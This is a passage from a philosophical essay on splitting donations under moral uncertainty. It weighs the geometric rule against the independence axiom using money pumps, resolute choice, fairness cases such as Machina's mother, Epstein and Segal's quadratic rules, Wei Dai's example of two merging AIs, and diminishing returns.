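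| Revision | Change their preferences, so that they now prefer Atlanta | If they need new preferences to escape the pump, the old ones still seem irrational |
| Constraint | Lose the ability to choose Boston | Making a plan doesn't take away the ability to break it |
| Second-order | Prefer Boston, but let a higher-level preference for steadfastness prevail | Whatever they care about belongs in the ordinary preferences that the axioms govern |
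| Fine-grained | Prefer "Atlanta, as planned" to "Boston, against the plan" | The plan's original reasons have lapsed, and it isn't worth keeping for its own sake |
| Conservative | Follow the plan unless they prefer to deviate | They do prefer Boston, so this doesn't help them |

Thornley reduces these objections to a dilemma. Resolute agents either act against their own preferences or change those preferences, and changing them does not defend the original ones.

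A defender of the counter-preferential account might say that the couple avoided the trader's fee by planning to go to Atlanta, so going there is better than what would have happened without the plan. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason to adopt the plan but is no longer a reason to follow it, because when the couple have to choose, the alternative to Atlanta is going to Boston, not paying the fee.

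Another problem for both the revision and constraint accounts is that if the couple can change their preferences or bind themselves, the decision tree should include those as additional options. For Odysseus, sailing past the Sirens tied to the mast was a different option from sailing past them untied. Once binding is a separate option, the couple may again have to pay for a lock. According to Wakker, the economist Robert Strotz doubted as early as 1956 that people could carry out such plans without a device to bind them, while McClennen and Mark Machina argued that they could.

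The best reply is that the couple do not prefer Boston when they choose. Kendiukhov gave Thornley a similar answer on behalf of growth-maximizers, arguing that their preferences are about the whole course of events and favour the same action at every point, so they neither act against a preference nor change one. Garrabrant makes the same point in remarking that the couple don't want to switch. On this reading, saying that they prefer Boston to Atlanta means only that they would choose Boston if California had never been possible.

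The implied weights make this reply more precise. A couple who use them rank Atlanta above Boston by 1.44 to 1.34 after the bad news, and they ranked the cities in that order before it too, so they have nothing to resist or revise. But a ranking with fixed weights obeys independence, so Gustafsson could say that the couple have conceded the point and now have the preferences a rational agent should have had all along. This concedes less than it seems to, because the couple still used the geometric rule to find the weights, and the money pump gives no reason against setting weights in that way. It does rule out applying the rule again after each piece of news.

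The choice between cities may also be too simple to show why someone would care about branches that didn't happen. In Machina's example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which child gets it but would rather toss a coin than choose. Abigail wins the toss, and the mother now wants to give her the treat rather than toss again. That seems reasonable, even though it takes into account the chance Benjamin had. Gustafsson answers that the mother cares about fairness, so a treat that Abigail wins in a fair toss is a different outcome from a treat she gets through favouritism. If outcomes are described that way, the mother's preferences don't violate independence.

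The same description could help the donor who funds poverty relief after a fair toss, but only if a moral view can be treated unfairly. Benjamin can resent having had no chance, but it is hard to see who could complain if the animal view had none. Kendiukhov worries instead that if outcomes can always be redescribed, no behaviour could violate the axiom, which would then be empty. Gustafsson tries to prevent this by counting two outcomes as different only if reason doesn't require indifference between them.

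Gustafsson also argues that a resolute prioritarian loses sight of what made the theory attractive. After heads, the committed donor turns down $10,000 for each cause and takes $19,000 for poverty relief and $5,000 for animals. The donor knows how the coin landed and still gives up $5,000 for animals, the cause that ends up with less, to gain $9,000 for poverty relief. Someone who adopted the geometric rule to make every gift a fair compromise won't get that from the committed version. The defender has to say that fairness always depended on the prospects before the toss, and that the donor has treated the animal view fairly because the coin could have landed the other way.

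### The moment from which to judge

Committed agents must judge plans from some starting point, and the choice of that point can determine what they do. The couple favour Atlanta if they judge plans from the week before the news about Bob's job. But suppose that a year earlier there was an even chance of a post for Alice in Denver, worth 0.3 to Bob and 1.0 to Alice, which didn't come through. Judged from before that outcome was known, the plan that ends with Atlanta gives Bob 0.57 and Alice 0.67, for a product of 0.382. The plan that ends with Boston gives them 0.61 and 0.65, for a product of about 0.397. Boston is therefore the right fallback if they judge from a year back, Atlanta if they judge from a week back, and Boston again if they judge after the news.

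Gustafsson objects that nothing makes one of these moments special. The first point in a decision tree is only where someone chose to start drawing it, and a larger tree would begin earlier. Starting from the agent's own first choice fails when several people act. Suppose one officer at a foundation decides after heads, another decides after tails, and neither has faced a choice before. Each judges from their own first choice and takes the even grant. Together, their choices leave both views with less than they could have had.

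Starting from the beginning of time would put everyone at the same point. Gustafsson objects that many people might never have existed, so it is unclear what level of well-being they could have expected then. Moral views don't have this problem, since a view can evaluate a history in which nobody holds it. But the donor had no credences in moral views at the beginning of time, so the geometric rule would have no exponents to use. One could use the donor's present credences instead, but then the plan would change whenever those credences did.

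Resolute choice is also difficult in practice. Wakker calls it intractable, because today's decision can depend on everything that might have happened and didn't. Machina suggests ignoring events from long ago if their effects have faded. This is sensible in ordinary life, but it sets no threshold for how much they must have faded, and the couple's verdict reverses between a week and a year.

Even with a fixed start, the agent needs to know what it would have done in the branches that didn't happen. Wakker's example is a person who likes certainty and whose options depend on a coin toss. After heads, the person can take an even chance of $112, an even chance of $100, or $40 for sure. After tails, the options are an even chance of $100 or $40 for sure. The best plan is to gamble on $112 after heads and on $100 after tails. If the $112 gamble is removed and the person assumes they would still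 have gambled after tails, the $100 gamble is the better choice after heads. But the best whole plan without the $112 gamble is to take $40 either way, which removes all risk. Wakker argues that resolute agents should follow the best whole plan that is still available, because otherwise their ranking of two options would depend on a third that they can't have. Wakker adds that readers who dislike this conclusion can count it against resolute choice.

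### When moral credences change

The implied weights depend partly on the agent's credences, and people change their minds about morality. In the simplest case, the donor can foresee the change. Suppose the donor will read a book on animal minds before giving the $10,000, and it is equally likely to raise their credence in the poverty view from 60% to 80% or lower it to 40%. A donor who applies the geometric rule again after reading it will split the money 80/20 or 40/60. Whether a committed donor would plan the same splits depends on how each view's expectation is calculated.

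One method calculates both views' expected satisfaction using the same even chance that the book supports the poverty view. The other calculates each view's expected satisfaction assuming that view is correct. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the book supports the poverty view is then 0.5 × 0.8/0.6, or two in three, if the poverty view is correct, and 0.5 × 0.2/0.4, or one in four, if the animal view is correct. The table gives the expected satisfaction for the poverty view first, then for the animal view.

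| Plan | Same chances for both views | Each view supposed correct |
|---|---|---|
| 60/40 whatever the book shows | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.40 |
| 80/20 or 40/60, following the new credences | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.67, 0.50 |
| Everything to the cause that is now more credible | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.67, 0.75 |

If the donor uses the same chances for both views, splitting afresh and ignoring the book are both among the best plans, because the donor's credence after reading will on average equal their credence now. If the donor instead works out the chances for each view by supposing that view correct, the best plan is to give everything to whichever view the book has made more credible. This plan does as well as splitting afresh for the poverty view and 50% better for the animal view. Maximizing a weighted sum leads to the same plan, with the new credences as weights and the two scales as they stand. A committed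 donor who uses this second method and expects to learn something important therefore stops splitting. The two methods correspond to the two columns for puppies and rainbows, since nosy hypotheses assign value to an outcome whether or not they are true.

A committed agent never refuses free information that it has planned for, provided nobody else reacts to what it knows. The agent could ignore the information and follow any plan that was available without it, so the information can't lower the best available product. An agent that judges afresh may refuse free information. If the donor with the two grants had to choose without hearing how the coin landed, they would take whichever uneven grant was on offer, and both views would expect more. A donor who foresaw this would pay as much to avoid hearing the result as to be bound to the better plan.

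Changes that nobody foresaw are harder to handle. Suppose the donor comes across an argument they had never imagined, and their credence in the animal view rises to 90%. The old plan doesn't cover this, and keeping the old weights would mean acting on credences they have given up. The natural response is to make a new plan. Doing so doesn't expose the donor to a money pump in Gustafsson's sense, which requires the agent to know the whole series of offers in advance, since an agent can lose money to someone who knows more without being irrational.

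A new plan may still have to deal with promises made under the old one. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, imagines moral views as parts of a person that strike bargains over time. One view holds that eating meat is seriously wrong, and another, a utilitarian view with more credence, holds that it is permissible. The utilitarian view gives way on meat in return for more charity work later. Suppose the person loses all confidence in utilitarianism before the charity work begins. If they keep the bargain, they give up time for a theory they now think false. If they drop it, the utilitarian view gave way for nothing, and any view that is losing credence would have reason to demand its share at once. A plan could have settled in advance whether the bargain would still hold, but only for the changes of mind the person thought to include.

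## The view that independence is the wrong test for combining moral views

Keeping to a plan can make it safe to break independence, but it is not a reason to do so. Fairness might be a reason, because someone who has to choose between rival claimants may have good grounds to ignore independence, even if it is sound advice for one person's gambles. Garrabrant thinks an individual can treat their own competing preferences as rival claimants.

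### A fair chance for each claimant

Peter Diamond raised the objection from fairness against Harsanyi's theorem in 1967. A government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens, and it doesn't mind which of them gets the good. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, explain that independence then makes tossing a coin exactly as good as choosing either citizen outright, so the government might as well give the good to the first. Many people would rather toss the coin, because that gives both citizens a chance.

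Epstein and Segal also quote an American judge who tried Holmes, a seaman who had helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge said that those on board should have drawn lots, which would have put people with equal rights on an equal footing and guarded against partiality. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* finds that even some very weak notions of fairness in chances are inconsistent with the independence axiom.

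With two equally weighted claimants, the geometric rule sides with Diamond, since it ranks a fair toss above both of its results.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, put the mother with one treat in the government's position. Suppose Abigail wins the toss and Benjamin asks for another. He can point out that his mother preferred a toss to giving Abigail the treat, and that she now has the same two options. The loser can make the same argument after every toss, so if she keeps accepting it, nobody gets the treat.

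Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, mention a worse version, in which the person slightly prefers one option but still likes the toss best. If the mother slightly favours Abigail, then whenever Benjamin wins the toss, she will reconsider and decide to give the treat to Abigail instead, so Benjamin never had a chance of getting it.

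Machina answers that Benjamin has already had his chance. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, quote the remark that a risk someone has borne is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", which doesn't make it irrelevant. If the mother tossed again whenever Abigail won, Abigail's chance would have been one in four from the start. So a mother who wants the chances to be even should give Abigail the treat, and that aim gives her a reason for resolute choice.

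The drawback of this answer is that people who care about fair processes as well as fair results face the same choice as Alice and Bob, between keeping to their plan and judging only by what can still happen, as Trautmann and Wakker (2010) show in *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency*. Machina's mother keeps to her plan. Trautmann and Wakker suspect that most people instead judge the process before the draw and the result after it, and add that any parent of two children has seen the loser do this.

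The coin toss did not persuade Harsanyi. Segal's *Randomization and Fairness* summarizes two of his replies, that one citizen still ends up with everything and that nobody has to obey a coin. Epstein and Segal discuss another reply, in which Harsanyi asked why a bureaucrat's lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". He also asked whether governments should shuffle people's genes if lotteries are so valuable. Epstein and Segal answer that nature has already held its lottery. After it, people no longer have equal claims to the best genes, so a second lottery would make things worse, just as a second toss would for Abigail.

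### Gambles and claims

Gul and Lantto's paper, which concerns one person's gambles over money, helps show where fairness might and might not matter. They defend a weaker condition than independence, called betweenness, under which a lottery between two equally good gambles is as good as either. One of their reasons is that it lets people make plans in pieces. Suppose someone has two equally good plans for getting to work: drive if it rains and cycle if it doesn't, or take the bus if it rains and walk if it doesn't. Driving if it rains and walking if it doesn't should then be just as good.

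The geometric rule violates betweenness too. If a donor with even credences must fund one cause and can flip a fair coin, the two best plans are to fund poverty relief on heads and animals on tails, or the reverse. Combining the heads half of the first plan with the tails half of the second funds poverty relief either way, which scores zero. The donor therefore can't decide what to do after heads without knowing what they would do after tails.

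In a footnote, Gul and Lantto set aside Machina's example of the mother because they think it depends on fairness in allocating an indivisible prize and may be less relevant to a theory of rational behaviour under uncertainty. A defender of the geometric rule needs this distinction, with strict axioms for gambles and looser ones for claims. But it helps only if combining moral views is more like sharing out a treat than like betting.

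### Epstein and Segal's rule

Epstein and Segal worked out what a society should maximize if it agrees with Diamond. They kept ex ante Pareto, continuity and Harsanyi's assumption that each person obeys expected utility theory. For the combined ranking, they replaced independence with two other conditions.

- **Randomization preference.** If two options are equally good overall but two people disagree about which is better, a fair coin toss between them is better than either. This contradicts independence.
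- **Mixture symmetry.** If two options are equally good overall, a lottery with probability α of the first and 1 − α of the second is exactly as good as one with the probabilities swapped. This is weaker than independence, which would make both lotteries exactly as good as the options themselves.

They prove that a ranking meets all these conditions exactly when it maximizes a quadratic function of people's expected satisfactions, meaning one built from squares, products of pairs and single terms. The function must rise with each person's satisfaction, and tied options must lie on curves that bow towards the origin, as they do under the geometric rule. For two people with satisfactions s₁ and s₂, their symmetrical examples take the form

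A(s₁² + s₂²) + 2s₁s₂, with A at least 0 and below 1.

At A = 0 this ranks options as Nash's product does, so the geometric rule with two equally credible views is one of Epstein and Segal's rules, as long as both satisfactions stay above zero. As A approaches 1, the expression approaches (s₁ + s₂)², which ranks options as a simple sum does.

They use the product to show how a fair-minded society avoids the endless toss. Two people need one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it. There are also two units of money. A person's first unit is worth 2 to them, and a second is worth 1 more. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so that each expects 7 and the product is 49.

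Suppose the first person wins the toss. Sharing the money as planned gives satisfactions of 12 and 2, with a product of 24, while giving both units to the loser gives 10 and 3, with a product of 30. A society that maximized the product again after the toss would therefore compensate the loser. If everyone foresaw this, each person would expect a satisfaction of only 6.5.

Epstein and Segal's remedy is to revise the function after the toss. The society should maximize

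s₁s₂ + 12s₁ + 2s₂,

which scores 172 for sharing the money and 156 for giving it all to the loser. The winner's extra weight is 12 because that is what the loser would have had if the coin had landed the other way, and the loser's is 2 for the same reason. Someone who had better prospects in the branch that didn't happen counts for less in the one that did. Epstein and Segal think the case for taking lost branches into account is much stronger for a society than for one person's gambles.

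The geometric rule differs from theirs when credences are uneven. For a donor with credences of 60% and 40%, funding poverty relief alone and funding animals alone both score zero, so mixture symmetry implies that the urn with six red balls and four blue ones ties with an urn that has the colours reversed. The two conditions together imply that a fair coin beats both. The geometric rule scores the first urn 0.51, the coin 0.50 and the reversed urn 0.47. The rules also differ when neither option scores zero. Options worth (0.4, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8) tie at 0.23, but a lottery with a two-thirds chance of the first scores 0.313 and one with a one-third chance of the first scores 0.303. With three views, the rules differ even when credences are equal, because the product then has three factors and is no longer quadratic.

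A donor could still get a 60/40 split from a quadratic rule. If poverty relief gets a share x of the budget, maximizing s₁² + 6s₁s₂ means maximizing 6x − 5x², which peaks at x = 0.6. But this rule needs a common scale for the two views. Multiplying the poverty view's satisfactions by a million would make the quadratic rule give poverty relief the whole budget, while the geometric rule would still recommend 60/40. So anyone who favors the geometric rule because it avoids comparing scales can't simply use Epstein and Segal's argument when credences are uneven.

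Both rules also go further than the argument from fairness does. The mother tosses a coin because she can't divide the treat. She would probably cut it in half if she could, but each child's expected share is the same either way, so a rule that depends only on expectations is indifferent between tossing and cutting. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider a defence of the toss: if every donor tossed a suitably weighted coin, donors as a group would split their money. They reject this defence because it uses an answer to moral uncertainty to help solve a coordination problem between donors. They prefer to settle how to choose under moral uncertainty before asking which methods have good results in practice.

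### Two AIs that might merge

A second argument for breaking independence relies on agreement and doesn't require any concern for fairness. In Wei Dai's example, one AI wants at least 60% of the universe turned into paperclips and another wants at least 60% turned into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if it reaches its goal and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they fight a destructive war or if each converts half the universe. Both would therefore like to merge.

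Suppose a merged AI could pursue the paperclip goal with a 95% chance of success or the staple goal with a 94% chance. If it adds the two satisfactions with equal weights, it makes paperclips. The staple AI can work this out beforehand, so it refuses to merge. Both might agree to a merged AI that tosses a coin to choose the goal, which would give them chances of 47.5% and 47%. But an agent that obeys independence can't strictly prefer a coin toss to both of its results. Wei Dai concludes that two rational AIs might agree to create only an AI that is irrational by the usual standard.

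One reply is that the two AIs could toss a trusted coin first and then build an AI with only the winner's goal. The new AI would obey all four axioms and would not want to toss again. This answers the argument insofar as it is a claim about what the merged AI must be like. The coin toss is part of the deal between the two original AIs, each of which obeys the axioms and prefers the deal to a war.

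A donor could copy the arrangement by drawing a ball from the urn and following the winning view from then on. But after drawing a red ball, the donor would still have 40% credence in the animal view, and would have to ignore that credence and any later evidence for the view. The paperclip AI doesn't have this problem when it wins, because it never thought staples might be what really mattered.

Agreement also doesn't determine the coin's odds. If each AI would have a 30% chance of success in a war, both gain from any toss that gives the staple AI between about a 32% and a 68% chance of winning. The odds they settle on depend on what each could get without a deal, and there is no fact about what a moral view could get without one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call talk of bargaining between theories "only metaphorical", since it is unclear what would happen if the theories failed to agree.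 The donor doesn't need the animal view's consent, because that view can't start a war or leave the negotiation.

### What a money pump can prove

If fairness justifies caring about chances, it may also weaken the money-pump argument for independence. Thoma argues this in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) by considering what an agent's ends are. An agent might care only about outcomes and treat prospects as means to them, or it might also care about prospects in their own right, as the mother cares that each child has a chance.

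If prospects are ends, a money pump proves nothing, because the agent never fails to pursue its ends. An agent that pays to lock in a plan gets the prospect it wants most of those it expects to be able to reach. If it doesn't pay and later abandons the plan, it again gets the prospect it wants most at that time.

If only outcomes are ends, losing the fee is a mistake, since the agent ends up worse off whatever happens. But the agent can avoid the mistake without adopting independence, by keeping to its plan at the one point where it ranks deviating higher. Thoma thinks this is permissible because a desire for outcomes seldom determines how much risk to take. If the Cookie Monster wants only cookies, it can reasonably keep 40 or trade them for an even chance of 100. On either account, rationality doesn't require independence.

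The second account doesn't help someone who follows the geometric rule, because it relies on state-wise dominance, which the rule can violate. This principle says that an agent should prefer one option to another if it leads to a better outcome however chance turns out. Suppose the donor has even credences and can choose between a certain grant worth (0.45, 0.45) and a coin toss between grants worth (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). The certain grant scores 0.45 and each of the others scores 0.4, so the donor ranks the certain grant above either outcome of the toss. But the toss itself scores 0.5, so the donor prefers it, violating state-wise dominance. If this is a fault, it can be shown without a trader who exploits the donor.

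So the donor has to say that chances matter in themselves. Thoma acknowledges that if any attitude to prospects can count as an end, every general principle about risk is open to challenge. Someone might toss a coin to decide which of two friends gets some candy, and then refuse to add a free extra piece that only one of them could win, because it would make their prospects unequal. The geometric rule doesn't support this refusal, since raising one satisfaction raises the product when the other is above zero. But a donor who defends the rule in this way can't use Thoma's argument to show that the refusal is irrational.

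In a footnote, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt argue more modestly that breaking independence is not in itself an objection to their rule, because any rule that truly differs from maximizing expected choiceworthiness must break at least one axiom of expected utility theory. They are right that requiring rules to satisfy every axiom would exclude all such alternatives from the start. They leave open whether this particular violation does harm, and the example of the donor who ends up with less on both views gives a reason to think it can.

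### Putting fairness into the outcomes

Some defenders of independence accept that the mother is right to toss the coin but deny that she violates the axiom. Gustafsson, for example, counts a treat won in a fair toss as a different outcome from one given through favouritism. According to Thoma, John Broome's defence of independence relies on the related claim that reasons for action come from what things would be like in some possible outcome. On this view, a fair toss can be better than favouritism only if its fairness is part of the outcome.

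*Social welfare functions and fairness* builds this idea into Harsanyi's theorem by treating procedures for allocating a good, such as a fair toss, as the objects of people's preferences. The theorem still yields a weighted sum of people's utilities, but a person's utility no longer has to rise linearly with their chance of getting the good. In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson similarly suggest that a half chance of getting a good can be worth more than half as much as the good. If a chance x were worth √x, for example, a fair toss between two people would be worth √0.5 + √0.5 ≈ 1.41, while giving the good to one of them outright would be worth 1.

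A critic who redescribes outcomes to include any attitude to chances therefore has no grounds to object to the geometric rule. If a chance x of full funding can be worth √x, it can also be worth log x, and the donor's sum is then 0.6 log x + 0.4 log(1 − x), which is the geometric rule.

A commenter on Garrabrant's post proposes a smaller change, in which Alice and Bob could share a utility function that depends on whether the job offer came, so that they value Atlanta more than Boston if Bob missed out on California. This deals with the story as Garrabrant tells it, but it doesn't reproduce the geometric rule. With the satisfactions used earlier, that rule has the couple fall back on Atlanta if the chance of an offer was 80% and on Boston if it was 30%. No offer came in either case, so the utility function would also have to depend on the chance of an offer to match both choices.

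Thoma shares Kendiukhov's worry that the axioms would rule out almost nothing if outcomes could be redescribed without limit, and adds that writing the whole prospect into every outcome is an unnatural way to describe what people care about. Bradley and Stefánsson leave open whether to redescribe the outcomes or drop the principle that conflicts with the coin toss.

The defender can accept either way of describing outcomes. If the descriptions leave out chances, the mother violates independence, which is a reason to doubt the axiom. If they include chances, neither she nor the donor violates it. Gustafsson's restriction counts outcomes as different only if reason doesn't require indifference between them. The critic could use it to excuse the mother and still condemn the donor, but would then have to show that it is unreasonable to care what chance a moral view had, and that doesn't follow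 from independence.

### Procedures and preferences

A different criticism is that we can't learn anything about rational preference from the examples of the mother, the couple and the AIs. Another commenter on Garrabrant's post argues that a couple has a procedure for making decisions rather than a preference. A procedure can be inefficient for good practical reasons, such as the risk that the people using it might lie about what they want. Its results may look like an irrational agent's preferences, but they don't show that a rational agent could have such preferences.

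The commenter adds that Alice and Bob could do better by compensating each other. With Boston as the fallback, Bob expects 0.92 and Alice 0.30. If they could transfer satisfaction one for one, Bob could give Alice 0.06, leaving him with 0.86 and her with 0.36. Both would do better than with Atlanta as the fallback, where Bob expects 0.84 and Alice 0.34. Garrabrant agrees that a couple who can make transfers at a fixed rate should maximize the sum, and says he chose a large decision so that they couldn't easily make such transfers. He also asks why Bob should count as having preferences if the couple doesn't.

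His question has some force, since a person with conflicting aims is a little like a couple. But the defender may do better to accept the criticism. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt already describe their rule as a way of choosing from a menu rather than as a ranking, and a donor can call it a procedure for settling a conflict without losing anything they need. The donor can then say that independence was the wrong test because it is an axiom about preferences.

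That reply doesn't excuse every result, because a procedure is still bad by any standard if it gives both people an expected 6.5 when it could have given them 7. If the geometric rule is a procedure, it needn't satisfy the independence axiom, but the sequential loss still counts against it. To avoid that loss, the donor must still revise the weights after each chance event, as Epstein and Segal do, or keep to a plan in some other way.

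### Whether a moral view can have a claim

The hardest objection is that moral views are hypotheses, so they can't be treated unfairly. Benjamin wants the treat and can resent having had no chance at it, but the animal view has no wants and isn't worse off if the donor gives it no money and no chance. Similarly, if the hypothesis that it will stay dry has a probability of 40%, nobody thinks fairness requires leaving an umbrella at home on 40% of days.

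One answer is that the claims belong to the beings the views are about. If the animal view is correct, a donor who funds only poverty relief leaves real animals with no chance of help. A coin toss would give them a chance, but the case still differs from the mother's, because she knows that both children want the treat and that neither has a better claim to it. The donor is sure that only one of the two views is correct, and the animals have this claim only if it is the animal view.

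Suppose a judge must award a ring to Ann or Ben, one of whom owns it, and the evidence makes it 60% likely that the owner is Ann. Giving the ring to Ann has a 60% chance of giving it to its owner, while drawing lots with a 60% chance for Ann and 40% for Ben lowers that to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. Ben could complain if the judge refused to hear him, but it is less clear that he could if the judge listened and then followed the evidence. The analogy is imperfect because Ben is a person and a moral view is not.

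Fairness to animals may also already be part of the animal view. A version of that view could hold that animals are wronged when they have no chance of help. It would then rank a lottery above certain neglect by more than the expected funding alone would justify. A weighted sum would count this in proportion to the donor's credence in the view, so the donor would not need a special rule for combining views in order to be fair.

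The judge in the longboat case gave a second reason for drawing lots, which is that they guard against partiality. This reason applies even when there is no victim. People who are unsure about morality tend to find convenient theories convincing, and a donor who likes meat may keep finding flaws in the animal view whenever money is at stake. Reserving a fixed share for each view in advance, at a calm moment, makes that harder. This is a good reason to treat hypotheses almost as if they were people, but it is a reason for fixed shares, and a donor who obeys independence could accept it too.

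## The view that proportional splits need no break with independence

A donor can obey independence and still divide the money if the causes have diminishing returns. So far, value has been linear in money on both of the donor's views. In practice, the first dollars given to a cause usually fund its best projects and later dollars fund weaker ones, so the weighted sum can recommend a split too.

### Diminishing returns

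Suppose satisfaction on each view's scale grows with the square root of the money its cause receives. If poverty relief gets a share x of the budget, the weighted sum is 0.6√x + 0.4√(1 − x). At the maximum, moving a dollar either way gains nothing, so 0.6/√x = 0.4/√(1 − x). Squaring both sides gives x/(1 − x) = 2.25, so poverty relief gets about 69% of the money.

With logarithmic returns, each doubling of a cause's funding does the same amount of extra good. If x is poverty relief's share, the weighted sum becomes 0.6 log x + 0.4 log(1 − x). This is the logarithm of the product that the geometric rule maximizes when returns are linear, so it peaks when poverty relief gets exactly 60%. If returns diminish faster, so that a share s produces value −1/s, poverty relief gets only 55%. Kaczmarek and colleagues conclude that the weighted sum supports a proportional split only by coincidence, for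 instance when returns diminish at exactly the right rate.

The split also depends on how the two views' scales compare. With logarithmic returns, each cause's share is proportional to the credence in its view multiplied by that view's stakes. If the donor decides that the stakes are twice as high on the animal view, the ratio changes from 0.6 : 0.4 to 0.6 : 0.8, and poverty relief gets 43%. If the stakes are a million times as high, poverty relief gets 1.5 cents of the $10,000. Diminishing returns therefore don't protect a donor from fanaticism or remove the need for a common scale.

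The size of the donor also matters, because returns usually depend on what everyone gives. Suppose other people spend $50 million on each cause and returns are logarithmic in the total. An extra dollar then adds more to the weighted sum if it goes to poverty relief, until poverty relief has one and a half times the funding of animal welfare. A donor with $10,000 can't give enough to reach that ratio, so all the money should go to poverty relief. A foundation with $100 million should give $70 million to poverty relief and $30 million to animals, which brings the totals to $120 million and $80 million. Diminishing returns can explain why a very large funder divides its money, but not why an ordinary donor should. Kaczmarek and colleagues treat returns as linear for a donor whose fortune is small next to global spending on the causes.

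Plant adds that this sort of splitting needn't involve moral doubt. A utilitarian with no doubts might fund AI safety research until the best opportunities had gone and then switch to poverty relief. Plant calls this diversification within a worldview, and thinks that people who split their money usually have diversification between worldviews in mind instead.

### The coin test

When the options involve no chance, a donor who multiplies linear satisfactions makes the same choices as one who adds logarithmic satisfactions with the same credences. The two differ over the urn with six red balls and four blue ones, since only the donor who multiplies is indifferent between drawing from it and splitting the money 60/40.

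The donor who adds logarithms strongly prefers the split, because the urn always leaves one cause with nothing and the logarithm approaches minus infinity as funding approaches zero. Even if the losing cause kept 1% of the budget, this donor would rather divide $2,140 for certain than draw from the urn to allocate the full $10,000. With square-root returns, the preference for the split is weaker, with scores of 0.72 for the split and 0.52 for the original urn.

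Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to split would be just as happy with the lottery, and they infer that the weighted sum handles the case better. Either the returns aren't really linear, and the weighted sum can justify the split, or they are linear, and splitting is no better than funding a single cause.

The geometric rule doesn't always fail this test. If both views have square-root returns, it scores the split higher than the urn, because both views prefer the split. But a donor with such views can already justify dividing the money by adding the two views' scores. The geometric rule seemed to be needed when returns are linear, but in that case it scores the split and the urn equally.

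When returns are linear, the weighted sum is also indifferent between the split and the urn, since both score 0.52. This is not an objection to the weighted sum, because it ranks giving everything to poverty relief above both. A donor with linear views can rank a real split above the urn only by giving up ex ante Pareto, which is the remaining way to avoid the conclusion of Harsanyi's theorem.

How much the test counts against the geometric rule depends on whether people actually reject the lottery and why. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt offer their own impression rather than a survey, and Lloyd is unsure in a footnote whether to agree with it. People might also reject the lottery for reasons unrelated to moral doubt, such as enjoying seeing both causes get something.

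Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reject the defence that donors who each draw lots would split their money as a group. If 10,000 donors each drew separately from the urn, poverty relief would almost certainly get between 58% and 62% of their money. But the defence has a further weakness, because if returns are linear for the group too, the group's split needs defending as much as a single donor's.

### A safe act that leads to uneven results

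Another example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt shows the kind of caution the geometric rule involves. An agent has equal credence in two views, and a fair coin decides between two states of the world. The first number in each pair is satisfaction on the first view's scale.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Expected | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe act | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Risky act | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 1.41 |

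(The paper prints 0.58 and 0.5, which are the base-2 logarithms of these means.) The expected values are the same as in the earlier illustration of moral risk aversion, so the weighted sum ranks the two acts equally and the geometric rule ranks the safe act higher, which has the same expected value on both views.

Whichever state occurs, though, the safe act leaves one view with 2 and the other with 1, just as the risky act does. The geometric rule would give the same score to an act worth 1.5 to both views for certain and to a fair coin toss between 3 for both views and nothing for either. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that the rule ranks acts that every view regards as safe no higher than gambles that every view expects to turn out either very well or very badly. A defender can answer that the views are indifferent to those gambles, so it isn't obvious why the donor should object to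 the risk.

### Taking logarithms of outcomes

Someone who wants more caution could take the logarithm of each view's satisfaction in each possible outcome, weight these logarithms by credence and add them. They would then average these sums, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. This rule maximizes the expected value of a fixed function of outcomes, so it obeys independence and Gustafsson's pump can't exploit it. It also recommends the 60/40 split when returns are linear, and it rejects the urn.

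However, this rule can overrule both views at once, just as ex post prioritarianism overrules Alice's interest in her coin toss. Suppose each view is neutral about risk, and the donor can either have an outcome worth 1 on both scales for certain or toss a fair coin for 1.9 on both or 0.5 on both. The toss has an expected value of 1.2 on each view, but the rule ranks it as only as good as a certain 0.975 on both, so the donor turns it down.

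This violation of ex ante Pareto takes only a single choice, whereas the geometric rule violates it only over a sequence of choices. The violation does not secure equality either. Gustafsson credits Ord with showing that the ex post theory can give everyone worse expectations while increasing inequality. In the donor's case, with even credences, the rule would also prefer a guaranteed outcome worth 1.1 on one scale and 0.9 on the other to the coin toss, although the toss treats the views equally both before and after the coin lands.

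Under this rule, a donor who was completely certain of one view would still refuse the toss, even though that view recommends accepting it. The rule's caution is therefore not a response to moral uncertainty. The geometric rule, by contrast, does what a view recommends when it is the only one.

None of this is a problem if the good done grows with the logarithm of funding. Suppose the toss gives each cause either $19,000 or $5,000, and the alternative is a certain $10,000 for each. On that assumption, both views prefer the certain grants, and so does the donor who adds their satisfactions. The problem arises when the donor applies a logarithm that is not part of the views themselves.

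Makins's proposal in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* could blur this distinction. It sets an option's value under a theory by how much the agent would desire the option, supposing the theory were true, instead of by how much value the theory assigns to it. This puts every theory on the scale of the agent's own desires and is meant to prevent one theory from swamping the rest. A donor whose desire to help each cause grew with the logarithm of its funding would then split 60/40. But if the theories valued money linearly, that donor would sometimes refuse gambles that every theory recommended.

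### Putting the scales on an equal footing

Adding utilities across moral views requires a common scale, but the scales that come from preferences over gambles have arbitrary units. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives the example of Alice and Bob, whose utility functions alone don't determine whether the gap between coffee and tea for Alice is twice the gap between beer and vodka for Bob.

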